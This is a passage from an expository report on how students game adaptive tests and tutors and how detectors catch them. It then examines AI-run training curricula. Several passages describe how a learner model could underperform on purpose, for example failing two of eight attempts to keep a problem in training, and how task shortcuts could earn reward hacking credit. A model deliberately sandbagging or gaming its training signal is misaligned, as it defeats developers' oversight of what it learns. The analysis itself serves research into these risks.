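This probably explains much of a disagreement in the research. In *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 examinees taking a 30-question test. They found that able examinees tended to gain from the Wainer strategy and weak ones to lose, the reverse of Gershon and Bergstrom's result. But they assigned every perfect score an ability of 3.5, on a scale where examinees average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An able examinee who corrected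 all 30 answers to easy questions therefore got the same 3.5 as one who had answered 30 hard questions correctly.

The simulation also included examinees who answered at random the first time through and honestly on review. With unrestricted review, the average effects were as follows, in the same units:

| Approach | Average error in the score | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
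| Honest, with no review | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Random answers, then honest review | +0.21 | 0.82 |
| Wainer strategy | +0.13 | 0.87 |

Both tricks raised scores a little on average but made them far less accurate, so using either one was a big gamble for an individual examinee. Failing on purpose worked no better than answering carelessly. An examinee could therefore benefit from the loophole by accident if she rushed through the test and then reviewed her answers carefully.

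In *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) found, using live test data and simulations, that the Wainer strategy sometimes inflated scores and sometimes lowered them. The outcome depended on factors including the examinee's true ability, how well she carried out the strategy, and whether the test estimated ability by maximum likelihood or a Bayesian method. A Bayesian method combines the answers with a prior expectation about ability, so even a perfect score produces a finite estimate.

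### The Kingsbury strategy

Examinees can also game an adaptive test without failing on purpose. The test usually follows a right answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one. An examinee who notices that the next question is easier can infer that her last answer was probably wrong, and change it on review. Papanastasiou (2001), in *A 'Rearrangement Procedure' for Administering Adaptive Tests When Review Options Are Permitted*, traces the idea to Green and colleagues in 1984. It became known as the Kingsbury strategy after G. G. Kingsbury elaborated it in 1996. The test's choice of question reveals information about the answer, much as the skill meter did in the Lisp tutor.

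People are poor at reading this signal. *The Accuracy of Examinee Judgments of Relative Item Difficulty* (Wise, 1997) reports two studies, of 77 and 62 undergraduates, who were not very good at telling which questions were harder. In a third study, of 243 statistics students, using the strategy only on guessed answers produced a small average gain, but using it on every pair of questions produced a loss, presumably because students changed correct answers. Cui and colleagues estimated the average gain at only 0.05, even though their simulated examinees could always detect a large enough drop in difficulty. Knowing that an answer is wrong removes only one option, which on a five-option question raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%.

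### When does failing on purpose pay?

Both strategies require the examinee to change answers later, and according to Wise and Kingsbury, almost no adaptive test in regular use allowed that around 2000. The reasons included concern about strategic use, longer testing times and less precise scores. Honest review does little harm. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright let 220 students revise their answers, and the ability estimates before and after correlated at 0.98. Letting examinees revise only within small blocks of questions removes most of the benefit of failing on purpose.

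If a test doesn't let examinees return to earlier questions, one who misses some on purpose can't correct them later. *Computer-Administered Test to Learn* (2015) points out that a good adaptive test should recover from a bad start if it has enough questions left. That recovery only brings her back toward the score she could have had anyway. The same note observes that many right answers on an easy test need not be worth more than fewer right answers on a hard one. This protection disappears if the score is the percentage correct, because an examinee might then miss a few early questions and more than make up for them on the easy ones that follow.

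So a learner who wants a high score benefits from failing on purpose only if the score ignores task difficulty or she can correct her answers later. Even with corrections, she gains very little if the scoring fully accounts for difficulty. Giving every perfect score the same fixed value doesn't fully account for difficulty, which is why it made the Wainer strategy more attractive.

A learner who wants easier work, whatever the score, may have a reason to fail on purpose. In a tutor with a mastery rule, though, failing usually brings more problems on the same skill. That works against a student who wants to finish, unless the school has capped the number of problems. Whether failure could benefit an AI model likewise depends on what its training rewards.

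## How is gaming detected from interaction logs?

Knowledge tracing ignores most of what a tutor records, including how long a student took on a step, what she typed and what she did next. Those details often reveal gaming. Since 2004, researchers have used them to build gaming detectors, programs that estimate whether a student was gaming.

### What a log records

Each time a student does something in a tutor, the program adds a line to its log. Levin, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, worked with logs from the Cognitive Tutor, which its publisher now calls MATHia. Their logs give the time, the problem and step, what the student typed and how the tutor responded, along with the current estimate that she has learned the skill. An invented stretch of log from a single step might look like this, leaving out the estimates:

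| Time | Student's action | Tutor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Enters 6 | Wrong |
| 2 s | Enters 7 | Wrong |
| 4 s | Enters 8 | Wrong |
| 6 s | Asks for help | General hint |
| 7 s | Asks for help | More specific hint |
| 8 s | Asks for help | Bottom-out hint: the answer is 24 |
| 20 s | Enters 24 | Right |

Knowledge tracing would count the first line as an error and skip the rest. Most people who read all seven lines would suspect gaming. To build a detector, researchers usually collect hundreds or thousands of such judgments, describe each stretch of log in numbers, and look for rules or a formula that reproduces the judgments from those numbers.

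### Labeling the examples

Baker and his colleagues first got their labels from classroom observers, who can see things that no log records, such as a student copying from a neighbor. But the observers' notes show only roughly how often each student gamed, not which lines of the log record gaming.

With text replays, a coder reads a short stretch of log, called a clip, and decides whether it shows gaming. Coders can do this years after the lesson, without visiting a school. In *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models* (2015), Paquette, Baker and colleagues used clips that contained at least five actions and lasted at least 20 seconds.

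Coders sometimes disagree, so researchers usually have two people label the same clips and then calculate Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clips on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports gaming. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Percent agreement alone would be misleading because gaming is rare. The expert who labeled algebra clips for Paquette and colleagues found gaming in 708 of 10,397 clips, or 6.8%. A coder who never reported gaming would agree with her on 93% of the clips but have a kappa of 0.

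In the think-aloud study of chemistry students, Zhang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.86 on 100 clips. Levin and colleagues reached 0.62 on 60 clips, just above the 0.6 that researchers often treat as the minimum for behavior this hard to define. Gaming appeared in about 5% of the clips they later labeled, so the 60 probably contained only about three cases, too few to test agreement well.

### Turning a clip into numbers

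A feature is a number calculated from the log that might help reveal gaming. Levin and colleagues calculated 17 features for each action. Several describe speed, including how long the action took compared with the average for that step. Others count recent behavior, such as errors in the last five actions, help requests in the last eight, and how many of the last five actions were on the same step. The features also cover the student's history, including her past error rate on the step and the tutor's estimate of how likely she is to know the skill.

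In the invented log, the student entered 7 two seconds after entering 6. If students average 15 seconds on this step, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, she was 2.6 standard deviations faster than average. By the last line, she had asked for help three times in her last eight actions, and her last five actions were all on one step.

Some features help to separate honest mistakes from guesses. One is whether an error is on the tutor's list of common errors, known as bugs, which include familiar misconceptions. A student who makes a listed error was probably trying to solve the problem, so these errors are less likely to be guesses than unlisted ones.

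A clip contains several actions, so the researchers summarized each feature in nine ways, such as its average, minimum and total over the clip. That gave them 153 numbers per clip.

### Rules based on an expert's judgment

One way to build a detector is to turn an expert's way of recognizing gaming into rules. Paquette and colleagues watched their expert label clips, asked her to think aloud, interviewed her, and labeled some clips themselves. They identified 19 things she looked for, such as a pause too short for thought or an answer very similar to the one before. From these they built 13 patterns, each two to four actions long. In one pattern, a student gets a step wrong and then quickly tries the same answer on a different step, where it is also wrong. In another, a student enters three similar answers in a row on the same part of a problem, and the first two are wrong. The student who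 entered 6, 7 and 8 would match this second pattern.

The detector labels a clip as gaming if it matches any of the patterns. On clips set aside for testing, its kappa with the expert was 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an earlier machine-learned detector for the same tutor. If the expert and the detector each marked 70 clips out of 1,000 as gaming, with a kappa of 0.33 they would both have marked only about 26 of the same clips. Two human coders who each marked 70 clips with a kappa of 0.62 would have about 45 in common.

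### Classifiers trained on labels

A classifier learns from labeled examples how to combine the features. Baker and colleagues built a detector for a middle-school lesson on scatterplots, using 26 features of each action. It estimated whether each action was gaming, then added up these estimates to predict how much of the time each student gamed. They fitted it to classroom observations. Training it to find only the students who gamed and learned poorly made it much better at distinguishing them from students who gamed and still learned.

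The detector scored 0.85 on A′ (pronounced "A prime"), a measure of accuracy equivalent to the AUC that Liu and colleagues used for learner models. This means that, given one student who games and learns poorly and one whom nobody saw gaming, the detector has an 85% chance of correctly identifying which is which.

Gaming is rare, which makes training harder because a classifier can be right 95% of the time by never reporting it. Levin and colleagues added artificial gaming clips, modeled on the real ones, until half the training examples were gaming, but did not change the test data.

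Paquette and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving a learning algorithm the building blocks of the expert's rules and letting it search for new combinations. On algebra clips, their best overall version reached a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.33 for the handwritten rules, and an A′ of 0.90.

### Item response models

Most rules and classifiers take little account of the task, which caused problems when *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* applied the 13 patterns to a different algebra tutor. The patterns flagged 18% of students' actions, far more than the 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies. The share flagged for each student had almost no correlation with learning (−0.02).

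Among students using the original version of the tutor, those with more flagged actions tended to score higher on the final test. This was because students who knew more at the start got through the early units faster and reached later exercises with drop-down menus, where the patterns flagged nearly everyone more often.

The researchers' solution resembles the Rasch model used in adaptive tests, which separates a person's ability from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form, their model separates a student's tendency to game, $\theta$, from the pull of the task format, $f$:

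$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + f$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the 13 patterns flag an action. The full version also includes the student's score on a first test and her practice with the format, and lets both effects differ between formats. In the fitted model, a typical student's action has about an 11% chance of being flagged when she writes an expression in a text box, 27% when she chooses from a menu and 3% when she fills in a table.

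Suppose one student works only on menus and another only on tables, and the patterns flag a quarter of each student's actions. The first student's odds of a flag are slightly below the typical odds for menus, while the second student's are about twelve times the typical odds for tables. So only the second student looks like a gamer, though a simple count would treat the two as equal.

The adjustment also changed the result of a 2020 experiment on a redesigned version of the tutor. The simple count suggested that students gamed the redesigned tutor less than the original. But only 6% of their work was in the menu-based formats, compared with 31% for students using the original, and there was no significant difference in gaming once the model accounted for this. If a detector doesn't account for the task, a change in the curriculum can therefore look like a change in student behavior.

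The leading examples of the three approaches have very different accuracy figures, partly because researchers judged them against different things:

| Approach | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules (Paquette and colleagues) | An expert's labels for clips | Kappa of 0.33 |
| Trained classifier (Baker and colleagues) | Classroom observations of students | A′ of 0.85 |
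| Item response model | Learning gains | Correlation of −0.18, compared with −0.02 for the rules alone |

For the item response model, a stronger negative correlation between gaming and learning counts as an improvement, because many earlier studies had linked gaming to poor learning. The correlation also became stronger in two later groups of students, from −0.04 to −0.20 in one and from −0.29 to −0.36 in the other, but it is still weak. The standard is also partly circular, because a measure of gaming chosen for its link to poor learning can't be independent evidence that gamers learn poorly. In one refinement, the researchers discarded the patterns that went with better learning in each format, which almost guaranteed a stronger correlation.

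### Holding out whole students

A detector can do well on its training examples by fitting their quirks, so researchers test it on examples they kept out of training. The choice of test examples matters a lot. In Paquette and colleagues' algebra data, the 59 students produced an average of 176 labeled clips each. Suppose one of them types unusually fast and also games often. If some of her clips are in the training data and others are in the test data, a classifier can learn to associate fast typing with gaming and label her test clips correctly. It may then wrongly label a fast typist who is good at math as gaming.

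Baker warns that a test on held-out actions may show only that a detector works on new actions by the same students. He recommends holding out whole students, or preferably whole classes or lessons if there is enough data. Levin and colleagues divided their students into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

Even then, the result applies only to the kind of new case that the researchers held out, so a test on new students in the same lesson doesn't show whether the detector will work in a different lesson. The item response model's developers also refitted it to each new group and never tested a fitted model on students it had not seen. That matters little for studying past data, but it matters a good deal for a tutor that has to respond to a new student during class.

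### New students, new lessons, new software

Baker and colleagues tested their classifier on a new year's students and on a new lesson. These are the A′ values for telling students who gamed and learned poorly from students who did not game:

| Training data | Same group and lesson | After transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 students, scatterplots | 0.85 | 0.76 (2004 students) |
| 2004 students, scatterplots | 0.92 | 0.77 (2003 students) |
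| 2004 students, scatterplots | 0.92 | 0.55 (geometry lesson) |
| 2004 students, geometry | 0.80 | 0.53 (scatterplot lesson) |

The detectors lost some accuracy with new students, but in a new lesson their accuracy was close to chance. This surprised the researchers, because the observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons. The best clues in both lessons were quick, repeated actions and errors, but in the scatterplot lesson these were often fast answers to steps that needed a number, while in geometry they included brief help requests. The six best features for one lesson had average correlations with gaming of less than 0.1 in the other.

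A detector trained on both lessons did reasonably well in each (0.82 and 0.77) but scored only 0.54 on the 2003 students. Later work cited by Paquette and colleagues got machine-learned detectors to generalize across lessons in the same tutoring system.

Paquette and colleagues applied the expert rules and the combined classifier from the algebra tutor, without retraining, to the scatterplot lesson, which runs on similar software, and to ASSISTments, which looks quite different. In the scatterplot lesson, the rules had a kappa of 0.46 to 0.48, better than in algebra, and the classifier had 0.43 to 0.44. In ASSISTments, kappa fell to between 0.23 and 0.26 for the rules and between 0.12 and 0.25 for the classifier.

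The rules performed more consistently across tutors, probably because the classifier was fitted more closely to the algebra tutor. But the scatterplot tests contained only 19 to 33 gaming clips each, too few for small differences to mean much. In the ASSISTments sample where the classifier's kappa was 0.12, its A′ was 0.89, so it was still good at ranking clips by how likely they were to show gaming. A new cutoff for reporting gaming might have recovered some of the lost agreement.

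### Sixteen years later

Labeling clips takes time, so developers rarely retrain gaming detectors, even when the software changes. To find out whether old detectors still work, Levin and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 2005 data, with 18,737 labels, and tested them on 594 newly labeled clips from 2021. The simplest was a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A random forest combines many such trees, and XGBoost builds trees in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the ones before. The fourth was a neural network. The table gives their AUC values:

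| Classifier | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

Only the decision tree still worked on students from 2021. The random forest, which had been the most accurate on held-out students from 2005, did no better than guessing, and XGBoost did worse. Given one gaming clip and one honest clip, XGBoost rated the honest one as more suspicious about two times in three. Random noise would have pushed that error rate toward one half, so a rate this high suggests that some features had come to mean nearly the opposite of what they meant in 2005.

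One cause may be the list of bugs, which developers had added to over the years. XGBoost's 2005 version depended heavily on whether errors were on the list, so a guess that was once an unlisted error could now look like an honest mistake. By 2021, students also had to wait a few seconds between hints, so they could no longer click straight through to the answer. A first hint no longer counted as an error. Levin and colleagues could not tell which changes were responsible, and students' habits may have changed too.

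The new data contained just 31 gaming clips, so the decision tree's score of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.05, and a real drop of 0.1 could have gone unnoticed. The tree was also a fairly mediocre detector in both years. A random forest trained on a few hundred clips from 2021 reached 0.93, far better than anything trained on the 18,737 old clips. If a developer can label a few hundred new clips, retraining looks like a better choice than relying on a simple method to keep working as the data changes.

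### Gaming or stuck?

The student in the invented log may not have been gaming. She may have thought her answer was off by one, tried the neighboring numbers, and asked for help when they failed. She may have spent the 12 seconds after the last hint working out why the answer was 24. A struggling student and a gaming student can produce the same seven lines in the log. A student can also be doing both, since students tend to game on steps they find hard.

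In the algebra tutor, the patterns may have flagged students who were not gaming. The tutor accepted 3*5+10 in a table column headed "Show your work" but rejected 15+10, which has the same value. A student who had done the math correctly might try several similar entries in quick succession, which would match the patterns. The patterns flagged students much less often as they got used to the tables, as one would expect if many had been working out which form of entry the tutor accepted. The researchers had not checked this explanation against what students typed. They also suggest that trying one menu option after another can be a genuine effort to learn when the options differ only subtly.

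Coders working from replays see a few actions at a time, without knowing how long other students took on the step or what the same student did before and after. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* argues that both kinds of information would help. If most students behave the same way on a step, the step is probably responsible. If a student gets a similar step right on her first try soon afterward, she probably learned something. But a tutor that has to decide immediately whether to intervene can't use that later success.

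The item response model adjusts for what students know by treating weaker students' extra guessing on menus as normal, and estimates each student's tendency to game from what remains. This protects students who guess because they are lost, but it also hides some real gaming by students who are behind, who may need the practice most.

Recordings of students thinking aloud provide evidence that isn't in the log. In the chemistry study by Zhang and colleagues, students in gaming clips more often went straight from reading out a hint or feedback to entering something. But some of their remarks in those clips, such as "What's wrong with my answer?", sound more like someone who is stuck than someone who doesn't care.

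Even what students say aloud is a poor guide to whether they are gaming. They voiced a plan in 21% of gaming clips and 27% of the others, so the absence of a plan is weak evidence that a clip shows gaming. The coders had also used only the logs to decide which clips were gaming. Their kappa of 0.86 shows that they applied the same standard, but both could have mistaken the same stuck student for a gamer.

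## How does AI-run training decide what a model practices next?

A tutoring program usually picks the next problem by a rule its designers wrote in advance. Much language model training works the same way, but researchers have begun letting AI models make some of the choices. In some published methods, a language model writes new problems on topics the learner keeps failing. In others, it acts as a teacher or sets problems for itself. Each method relies on some measurement of the learner's behavior, and the learner could game the method wherever it can affect that measurement.

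### Selecting problems by solve rate

The simplest adaptive curriculum keeps a fixed pool of problems and trains the model on those of suitable difficulty. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that runs throughout training:

1. The model makes a group of rollouts on a problem from the pool.
2. A program checks the answers and calculates the solve rate.
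3. If the solve rate falls between a lower and an upper threshold, the problem goes into the next batch. Otherwise the program leaves it out.
4. When the batch is full, the model trains on it, and the procedure starts again.

The learner attempts the problems, and a fixed rule does everything else. Many developers also filter their problems once before training begins. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they often keep only those that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

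The preference for middling difficulty comes from GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. Suppose each rollout on a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. As Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the chance of a mixed group is therefore

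$$s(p;G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is about 0.99 at a solve rate of 0.5, 0.90 at 0.25 and 0.34 at 0.05. The formula is symmetrical, so the chance is also 0.34 for a problem that the model solves 95% of the time. The chance peaks at a solve rate of 0.5 for any group size, but the curve is fairly flat around the peak. With eight rollouts, the chance is about 0.90 or higher for any solve rate between 0.25 and 0.75.

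Evenly split groups also produce larger updates. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1, the usual version of GRPO scales its update by

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of rollouts that succeed. This is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It multiplies a second quantity, the contrast between the successful and failed rollouts, which sets the direction of the update. With four successes in eight, $\sigma$ is 0.50, and with one success it is 0.33.

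Unmixed groups, in which the rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, are common. Bay and Yearick used records of a small Llama model attempting 215,608 math problems 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be unmixed. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many rollouts per problem. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards unmixed groups and draws more problems to replace them.

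A mixed group guarantees that the model receives an update, but the update may not teach it anything useful. *PATS* (2026) proves that the peak is at 0.5 but warns that this is no reason to keep every task there. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether harder tasks help, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They sorted the problems into five bands of difficulty and re-estimated each problem's band as the model improved. A model that always trained on the middle band scored 64.5% on the test. Another model trained on the bands in order, from easiest to hardest, and scored 65.9% after the fourth band and about 64% after the fifth. These are averages over three runs and the differences are small, so the results support only a modest step beyond medium difficulty.

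Difficulty also changes during training. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through a training run, estimating each one's solve rate from 32 rollouts, and found that many problems became easier and then harder again, or the reverse. *Where Groups Split* (2026) adds that a problem's solve rate determines its current chance of producing a mixed group but is a poor guide to how that chance will change. Trainers therefore have good reason to keep measuring difficulty, which also means that the model's recent behavior continues to influence what it practices.

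In this kind of curriculum, a model can lower its solve rate simply by giving wrong answers, but can raise it only with answers that the checker accepts. Suppose training keeps problems with solve rates between 20% and 80%, and the model can solve a certain problem every time. If it succeeds in all eight attempts, the problem drops out of training. If it fails two of the eight, the solve rate is 75% and the problem stays.

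Some curricula use other measurements. Yang and colleagues describe FR3E, a method that finds the points in a rollout where the model was least certain of its next token and starts new rollouts from there. The model's own token probabilities therefore determine where it practices.

### Writing new problems for weaknesses

A fixed pool may contain too few problems of the kind a model most needs. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, had language models write more. The method begins with a round of ordinary reinforcement learning, during which a program records the model's accuracy on every problem in each epoch, or pass through the problems. It counts a problem as a weakness if it meets two criteria:

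- the model's accuracy never reaches 50% in any epoch;
- its accuracy tends to fall over the epochs, meaning that a straight line fitted to the scores slopes downward.

A problem would count as a weakness if accuracy on it fell from 40% to 30% to 20%, but not if accuracy rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, because the model was already learning it. Taken literally, the second criterion also excludes a problem that the model failed every time, since accuracy stayed at zero and never fell.

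The program then divides the new problems among topics in proportion to how often the model failed each one. If 30% of algebra problems and 10% of geometry problems were weaknesses, and there were no other topics, algebra would get three-quarters of the new problems. The remaining steps are:

1. A language model extracts the concepts behind the failed problems.
2. A program recombines concepts within each topic, favoring ones that fit together.
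3. A language model writes a new problem from each combination.
4. Two language models rate the problem for accuracy, solvability and coverage of the concepts. A program discards it if it gets any "bad" rating or too few "perfect" ones.
5. A reasoning model answers the problem several times, and the program keeps it only if at least half the answers agree. The agreed answer becomes the reference answer.
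6. The learner attempts the problem, and the program keeps it if the solve rate is within a set range, such as 25% to 75%.

The learner then continues training on the old and new problems together. A fixed rule identifies the learner's weaknesses from its scores, and other AI models write and check the new problems. The learner doesn't report what it finds difficult, even though SwS stands for "Self-aware Weakness-driven problem Synthesis".

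Liang and colleagues generated 40,000 problems for each model they trained. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on eight math benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for a model trained for the same number of steps on the original problems. Part of this 10-point gain comes from two small competition tests that were scored on a single attempt. Liang and colleagues also report averages over 32 attempts at those tests, and using them would reduce the gain to about 8 points. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of targeting weaknesses from that of having 40,000 new problems.

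In SwS, the learner controls its accuracy in each epoch, so it has some influence over the subject matter of its training problems as well as their difficulty. If its score on geometry problems falls, it gets more geometry. Its solve rate on each new problem also determines whether that problem passes the last filter and enters training.

AI models can also build tasks for agents, which are models that take actions in software over many steps. These tasks need written instructions, a working environment and tests of the result. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) starts from existing tasks and selects a change to each one that should bring its difficulty close to the limit of what the current model can do. A language model then makes the change. If a task is too hard, the change can be a simplification that helps the model work up to the original.

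### Proposers and solvers

In self-play, the proposer writes tasks and the solver attempts them, so training needs no fixed pool of problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) introduced a version in which one language model plays both roles without any human-written training tasks. For a typical coding task, a round goes like this:

1. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program to make sure that it works, and records the output.
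3. As solver, the model sees the program and the input and tries several times to predict the output.
4. A checker compares the predictions with the recorded output and calculates the solve rate.
5. The solver receives a reward for correct predictions and the proposer receives one for a task of useful difficulty. Both rewards update the same weights.

In other tasks, the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the three types of task to deductive, abductive and inductive reasoning. The model writes and solves all the tasks, while the checks and reward formulas are fixed.

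Proposer rewards differ in the difficulty they favor. Absolute Zero's coding system gives the proposer a reward of $1 - \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the measured solve rate, as long as some attempts succeed and some fail. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses $1 - |2\hat p - 1|$, which is highest when half the attempts succeed.

| Successes in eight attempts | Difficulty reward in Absolute Zero | Difficulty reward in Explorer-Zero |
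|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | None | 0 |

The first formula pushes the proposer toward tasks the solver can barely manage, and the second toward tasks most likely to produce a mixed group.

Explorer-Zero trains agents to work in simulated households, science experiments and everyday apps. The starting situation may not show which tasks are possible, so a proposer explores first. It then states a task and carries it out, marking each subtask as it completes it. A program saves the state of the environment at each mark. The solver starts from the same situation with only the written task, and the program compares the states the solver reaches with the saved ones.

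A solver that fails a task still gets partial credit for the subtasks it completed. This helps with hard tasks, because eight failed attempts can still produce a training update if some got further than others. Training alternates between the two roles, keeping one fixed while the other learns. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 62.7% for reinforcement learning on human-written tasks.

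The solver controls its solve rate, as it does when a program selects tasks from a fixed pool, but this affects later tasks less directly. Its successes and failures determine the proposer's reward, which in turn changes the tasks the proposer writes. The proposer has more direct control because it chooses what each task contains. In Explorer-Zero, it also earns bonuses for marking more subtasks and using more kinds of action. If the two roles share weights, as in Absolute Zero, an update to one can change the other, so the learner helps write its own curriculum.

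Solve rate is also a crude measure of what a task teaches. Two coding tasks may be equally hard even though only one exercises a skill that is useful elsewhere. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of usefulness. For each proposed task, it calculates how training on the correct answer would change the solver's weights. It then compares the direction of that change with the direction that would improve the solver's answers to 32 reference math problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two directions are closer.

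Over three training runs, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. A single run that trained only the solver reached 48.0% accuracy on mathematics, about the same as the 47.7% with the difficulty reward. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty may therefore have added little outside coding.

CompassPlay also leaves the coding solver less room to influence the proposer's reward through its attempts. A task is eligible only if some attempts succeed and some fail, but the score itself depends on the solver's weights and the correct answers. The solver could therefore act on a preference about a task's effects only by making all its attempts succeed or all of them fail.

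### Teachers that adapt to the learner

Human tutors learn from what students say as well as from whether their answers are right. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do something similar with simulated students. The teacher model privately solves a math problem, then tutors a weaker model over several turns. The student then attempts the problem several times with the accepted parts of the conversation in its prompt. The teacher's reward is the student's accuracy after tutoring minus its accuracy without it.

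Each simulated student has a hidden type, and most types respond to only one style of teaching. One type responds to having the problem broken into subgoals, another to comparing approaches, and a third to being told what was wrong with its last attempt. Telling a model to prefer one style did not produce students with clearly different needs, so Xu and colleagues placed two automatic checks between teacher and student. One blocks messages that give away the final answer, and the other blocks messages in the wrong style. After a blocked message, the teacher receives a scripted complaint such as "Tell me the step-by-step plan." The teacher must infer the student's type from these complaints and the student's other replies.

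The students solved 36% of the problems unaided and 49% after lessons from an untrained teacher. They solved 69% with a teacher trained on several types of student, even though some of them were of types absent from its training, and 52% with a teacher trained only on students with no preferences. Learning to adapt therefore mattered a good deal in this setting. But the students' complaints were scripted to state what they wanted, which made them much easier to interpret than a real student's confusion.

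In Sherpa, AI models play the teacher and student and check the messages, while the test and reward follow fixed rules. The student's replies influence what the teacher does next, and the student's test results determine how the teacher learns. But the student's weights never change, so Sherpa trains only the teacher, which is half of a full diagnosis loop. If a developer trained the student too, its replies could affect which lessons it trained on, and its scores before and after tutoring could affect which teaching methods the teacher kept.

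The hint-writing method of Xia and colleagues already trains both the hint writer and the learner, and it bases each hint on one of the learner's failed attempts. The learner therefore controls the evidence that it failed and the mistakes that the hint is meant to address.

### Diagnosing failures

A low solve rate shows that a model fails at something but not why. An agent that doesn't deliver a report may have found the calculation too hard, or it may have finished the calculation and never saved the file. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proposes an explanation for a failure and then tests it.

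An AI model first adapts an existing benchmark task into a new one. If the agent fails, a language model reads the record of its actions and identifies the mistake, when it happened, the condition that triggered it, and an action that would have corrected it. For example, if the agent was asked to deliver a report but never saved it, the mistake is stopping without saving, and the trigger is the requirement to deliver a file.

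The system then builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or output format. A task about analyzing a spreadsheet might become one about querying a database, still with a file to deliver at the end. The same agent attempts each sibling task, and a language model judges whether it makes the same mistake. A fixed rule turns these judgments into a verdict:

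| Result on the sibling tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least three tested, and the mistake recurs in two-thirds or more | A recurring behavior of the agent |
| At least three tested, and the mistake recurs in some but fewer than two-thirds | Weak evidence |
| At least three tested, and the mistake never recurs | Specific to the original task |
| Fewer than three tested | Unverified |

Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 met the standard for recurring behavior, 26 had weak evidence, 48 appeared specific to the original task, and 25 had too few siblings to judge. Only about one in five of the explanations with enough siblings described a clearly recurring problem, so a plausible account of a single failure is a poor basis for deciding what a model should practice. But three siblings is a small sample, and a mistake that occurs in 30% of suitable tasks would appear in none of them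 about a third of the time.

Building reliable tasks was also difficult. Huang and colleagues first checked that a known solution passed each task and that doing nothing failed. A separate AI reviewer then looked for problems these checks could miss. In 565 of 1,451 attempts to build a task, the reviewer found a shortcut that would have earned credit without the intended work. The system repaired or rejected faulty tasks, but a training loop with weaker checks could reward the shortcuts.

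ProbeAgent bases its diagnosis on the agent's actions and on whether a mistake recurs, both of which the agent controls. The diagnosis is still harder to influence than a single solve rate, because a misleading failure would have to look like the same mistake in several different settings. However, ProbeAgent doesn't train the agent, and SwS trains on failures without testing why they happened. Sibling tasks could plausibly serve as practice once a diagnosis had been confirmed, but evidence that an agent repeats a mistake doesn't show that training on similar tasks would fix it.

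### What laboratories disclose

Leading AI companies publish much less about their curricula. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe reinforcement learning environments as central to how these companies now train their models. An environment includes tasks, a setting to attempt them in, and a way to score the result. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Spending on that scale shows that training tasks matter a lot to the company, but it doesn't show how many of those tasks AI models write.

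Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark expects AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own. Training a successor would presumably include choosing its tasks, but Clark was describing a possible future, not current practice.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. In nearly all of them, the improvement signal is automatic but people still audit the results. They caution that outsiders can see work inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories choose to publish. In the published experiments with SwS, Explorer-Zero, CompassPlay and Sherpa, researchers trained models with at most 32 billion parameters. These experiments show that AI models can help run a curriculum,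 but not how often the largest models learn from one.

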